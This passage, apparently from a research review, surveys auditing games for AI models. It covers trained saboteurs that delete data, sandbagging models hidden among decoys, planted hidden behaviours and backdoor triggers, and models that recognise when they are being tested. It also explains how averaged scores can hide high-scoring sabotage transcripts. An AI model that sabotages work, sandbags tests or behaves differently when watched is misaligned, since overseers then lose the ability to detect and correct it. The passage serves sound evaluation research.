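3. The conversation continues for several turns. The auditor can go back to an earlier point and try a different approach.
4. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it for behaviors such as deception and sycophancy.

In the AuditBench runs, an early version of Petri helped agents identify some behaviors but hindered them on others. Agents given its summaries identified a model's habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but identified a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone. Most of its seeds dealt with sabotage and similar dangers, and agents that read the summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without them.

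Another red-teaming agent, which Anthropic built to assess Claude 4, found 7 of 10 planted behaviors. With only ten behaviors, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. It also produced many transcripts that merely looked concerning, and a person had to review them.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested how well Petri works with a human auditor. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and added two models without this training. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who normally does such audits then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and classified all five correctly.

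Petri's report and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The judge had scored the other two's individual transcripts correctly, but averaging hid the high scores. For example, if 20 of 2,100 transcripts show blatant sabotage and score 10 out of 10 for concern, while the rest average 2, the overall average is only about 2.08. The researcher found the saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

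This test was easy in one respect, because Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. Three models are also too few to establish high recall, since an auditor who catches half of all saboteurs would still catch all three one time in eight.

### False alarms on innocent models

Every team in the game by Marks and colleagues knew that the model had a planted behavior, so the game couldn't measure false alarms. Treutlein and colleagues included two benign models, which still raised some suspicion. One had given a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. The researcher put the chance that either was a saboteur below 50%, but would have investigated further in a real audit.

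False alarms were a much bigger problem when a second team tried to cause them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK's AISI in which investigators were given five models. Two were sandbagging, meaning they deliberately scored below their ability on some tests. The other three performed normally but had been given harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators.

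After 160 person-hours, the investigators had classified one of the five models correctly. They had caught one of the two sandbaggers but also flagged all three models that were not sandbagging, for a recall of 50% and a precision of 25%. In a second phase they could also train the models, which exposed the sandbagger they had missed. After another 80 person-hours, they had still classified only two of the five correctly.

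Most models that developers audit before release probably have some harmless oddities, so games without harmless models make auditing look easier than it is. The decoys in this game were unusually difficult, though, because people had designed them to fool the investigators.

### Are planted behaviors easier to find than natural ones?

Planting a behavior can leave clues that a natural fault wouldn't. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reported that asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often revealed a planted false fact, because the training documents tended to describe the fact as surprising.

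In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) compared models trained in different ways to have the same harmless habit, such as mentioning submarines in any conversation about the military. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, then tried to detect it from the models' internal activity. Success depended strongly on the training method. Habits were often harder to detect when they had been worked into the data from the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural habit might arise. They were generally much harder to detect in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers.

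These results suggest that the usual planted behaviors are too easy to find. But *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reports that crude training can also make a behavior harder to find. The paper applied the logit lens, a tool that translates a network's intermediate activity into words, to 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues' project. The lens detected the planted behaviors better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). In another collection, some models had learned to answer only "yes" or "no" and gave no explanation when asked for one, which left an investigator with less evidence.

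Both papers mainly tested small models and tools that examine a model's internals. They show that recall depends on how researchers planted the behavior, but they don't show whether success rates for natural faults would be higher or lower than AuditBench's.

### Dispositions and wasted effort

Most of the 14 behaviors planted in AuditBench's models are dispositions, such as a secret loyalty or a tendency to flatter. Hard-coding test answers most resembles the shortcuts that real coding agents take. None of the behaviors is a habit of wasting effort, such as searching again after finding the answer.

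An auditor can sometimes detect a secret loyalty from a single reply, but one unnecessary search is only weak evidence of a planted behavior. Treutlein and colleagues describe the same difficulty with subtle sabotage, where each bad action looks like an honest mistake. They suggest that auditors may have to measure a model's average performance over many tasks, but they haven't seen their automated auditors do this effectively.

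We therefore can't infer much from the success rates about how often an auditor would notice dithering. Researchers could test this directly by training a coding agent to reread files unnecessarily while still passing its tests. An auditor who compared the agent's step count with another agent's might find this habit quickly, while one who only chatted with the agent probably wouldn't.

### Models that recognize an audit

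Audits can mislead if the model recognizes them, as can the tests OpenAI compared with real ChatGPT conversations. The saboteurs in Treutlein and colleagues' game were not trained to recognize audits, so the game doesn't show whether Petri would catch a model that can recognize them.

Petri's developers have tried to make its scenarios more realistic. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 new scenarios and measures meant to make tests harder for the target model to recognize. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an add-on that runs the target model inside a real product's software, with that product's instructions and tools. The auditor then only has to play the user, so there are fewer invented details that could reveal the test.

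In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real instructions, tool descriptions and code. They measured realism with a win rate that is higher when audits are harder to distinguish from real use. In audits for reward hacking, the win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly. Recognizing the test may have had little effect on this behavior, or the improved audits may still have been too easy to recognize. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* reports that the add-on, combined with repeated revision of the auditor's messages, tripled the win rate. The target models also mentioned much less often that they were being tested.

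### Robots, game agents and image classifiers

Some experiments with robots and simulated agents also have a known answer. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested whether detectors could tell acceptable traffic controllers from ones that exploited a flawed reward, and Mehta and colleagues tested their diagnostic tool on agents they had deliberately damaged. These tests are easier than an auditing game in one way, because the software only had to classify a policy or a failure, whereas Marks and colleagues' teams had to work out what the hidden behavior was.

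In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) ran a game with image classifiers. One team trained pairs of networks to recognize objects in photographs. One network in each pair also learned to label an image as a truck if it had a small red triangle in the corner, which it did about 90% of the time. On ordinary images, the two networks' accuracy differed by only 0.4 percentage points on average.

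The other team had to pick out the altered network. Adding random noise to the images and comparing the drop in performance identified it 58% of the time, barely better than guessing. Altering the images with small changes calculated to cause mistakes worked 82% of the time, and 100% of the time after a hint led the team to look only at trucks. Even then, the team couldn't reconstruct the red triangle.
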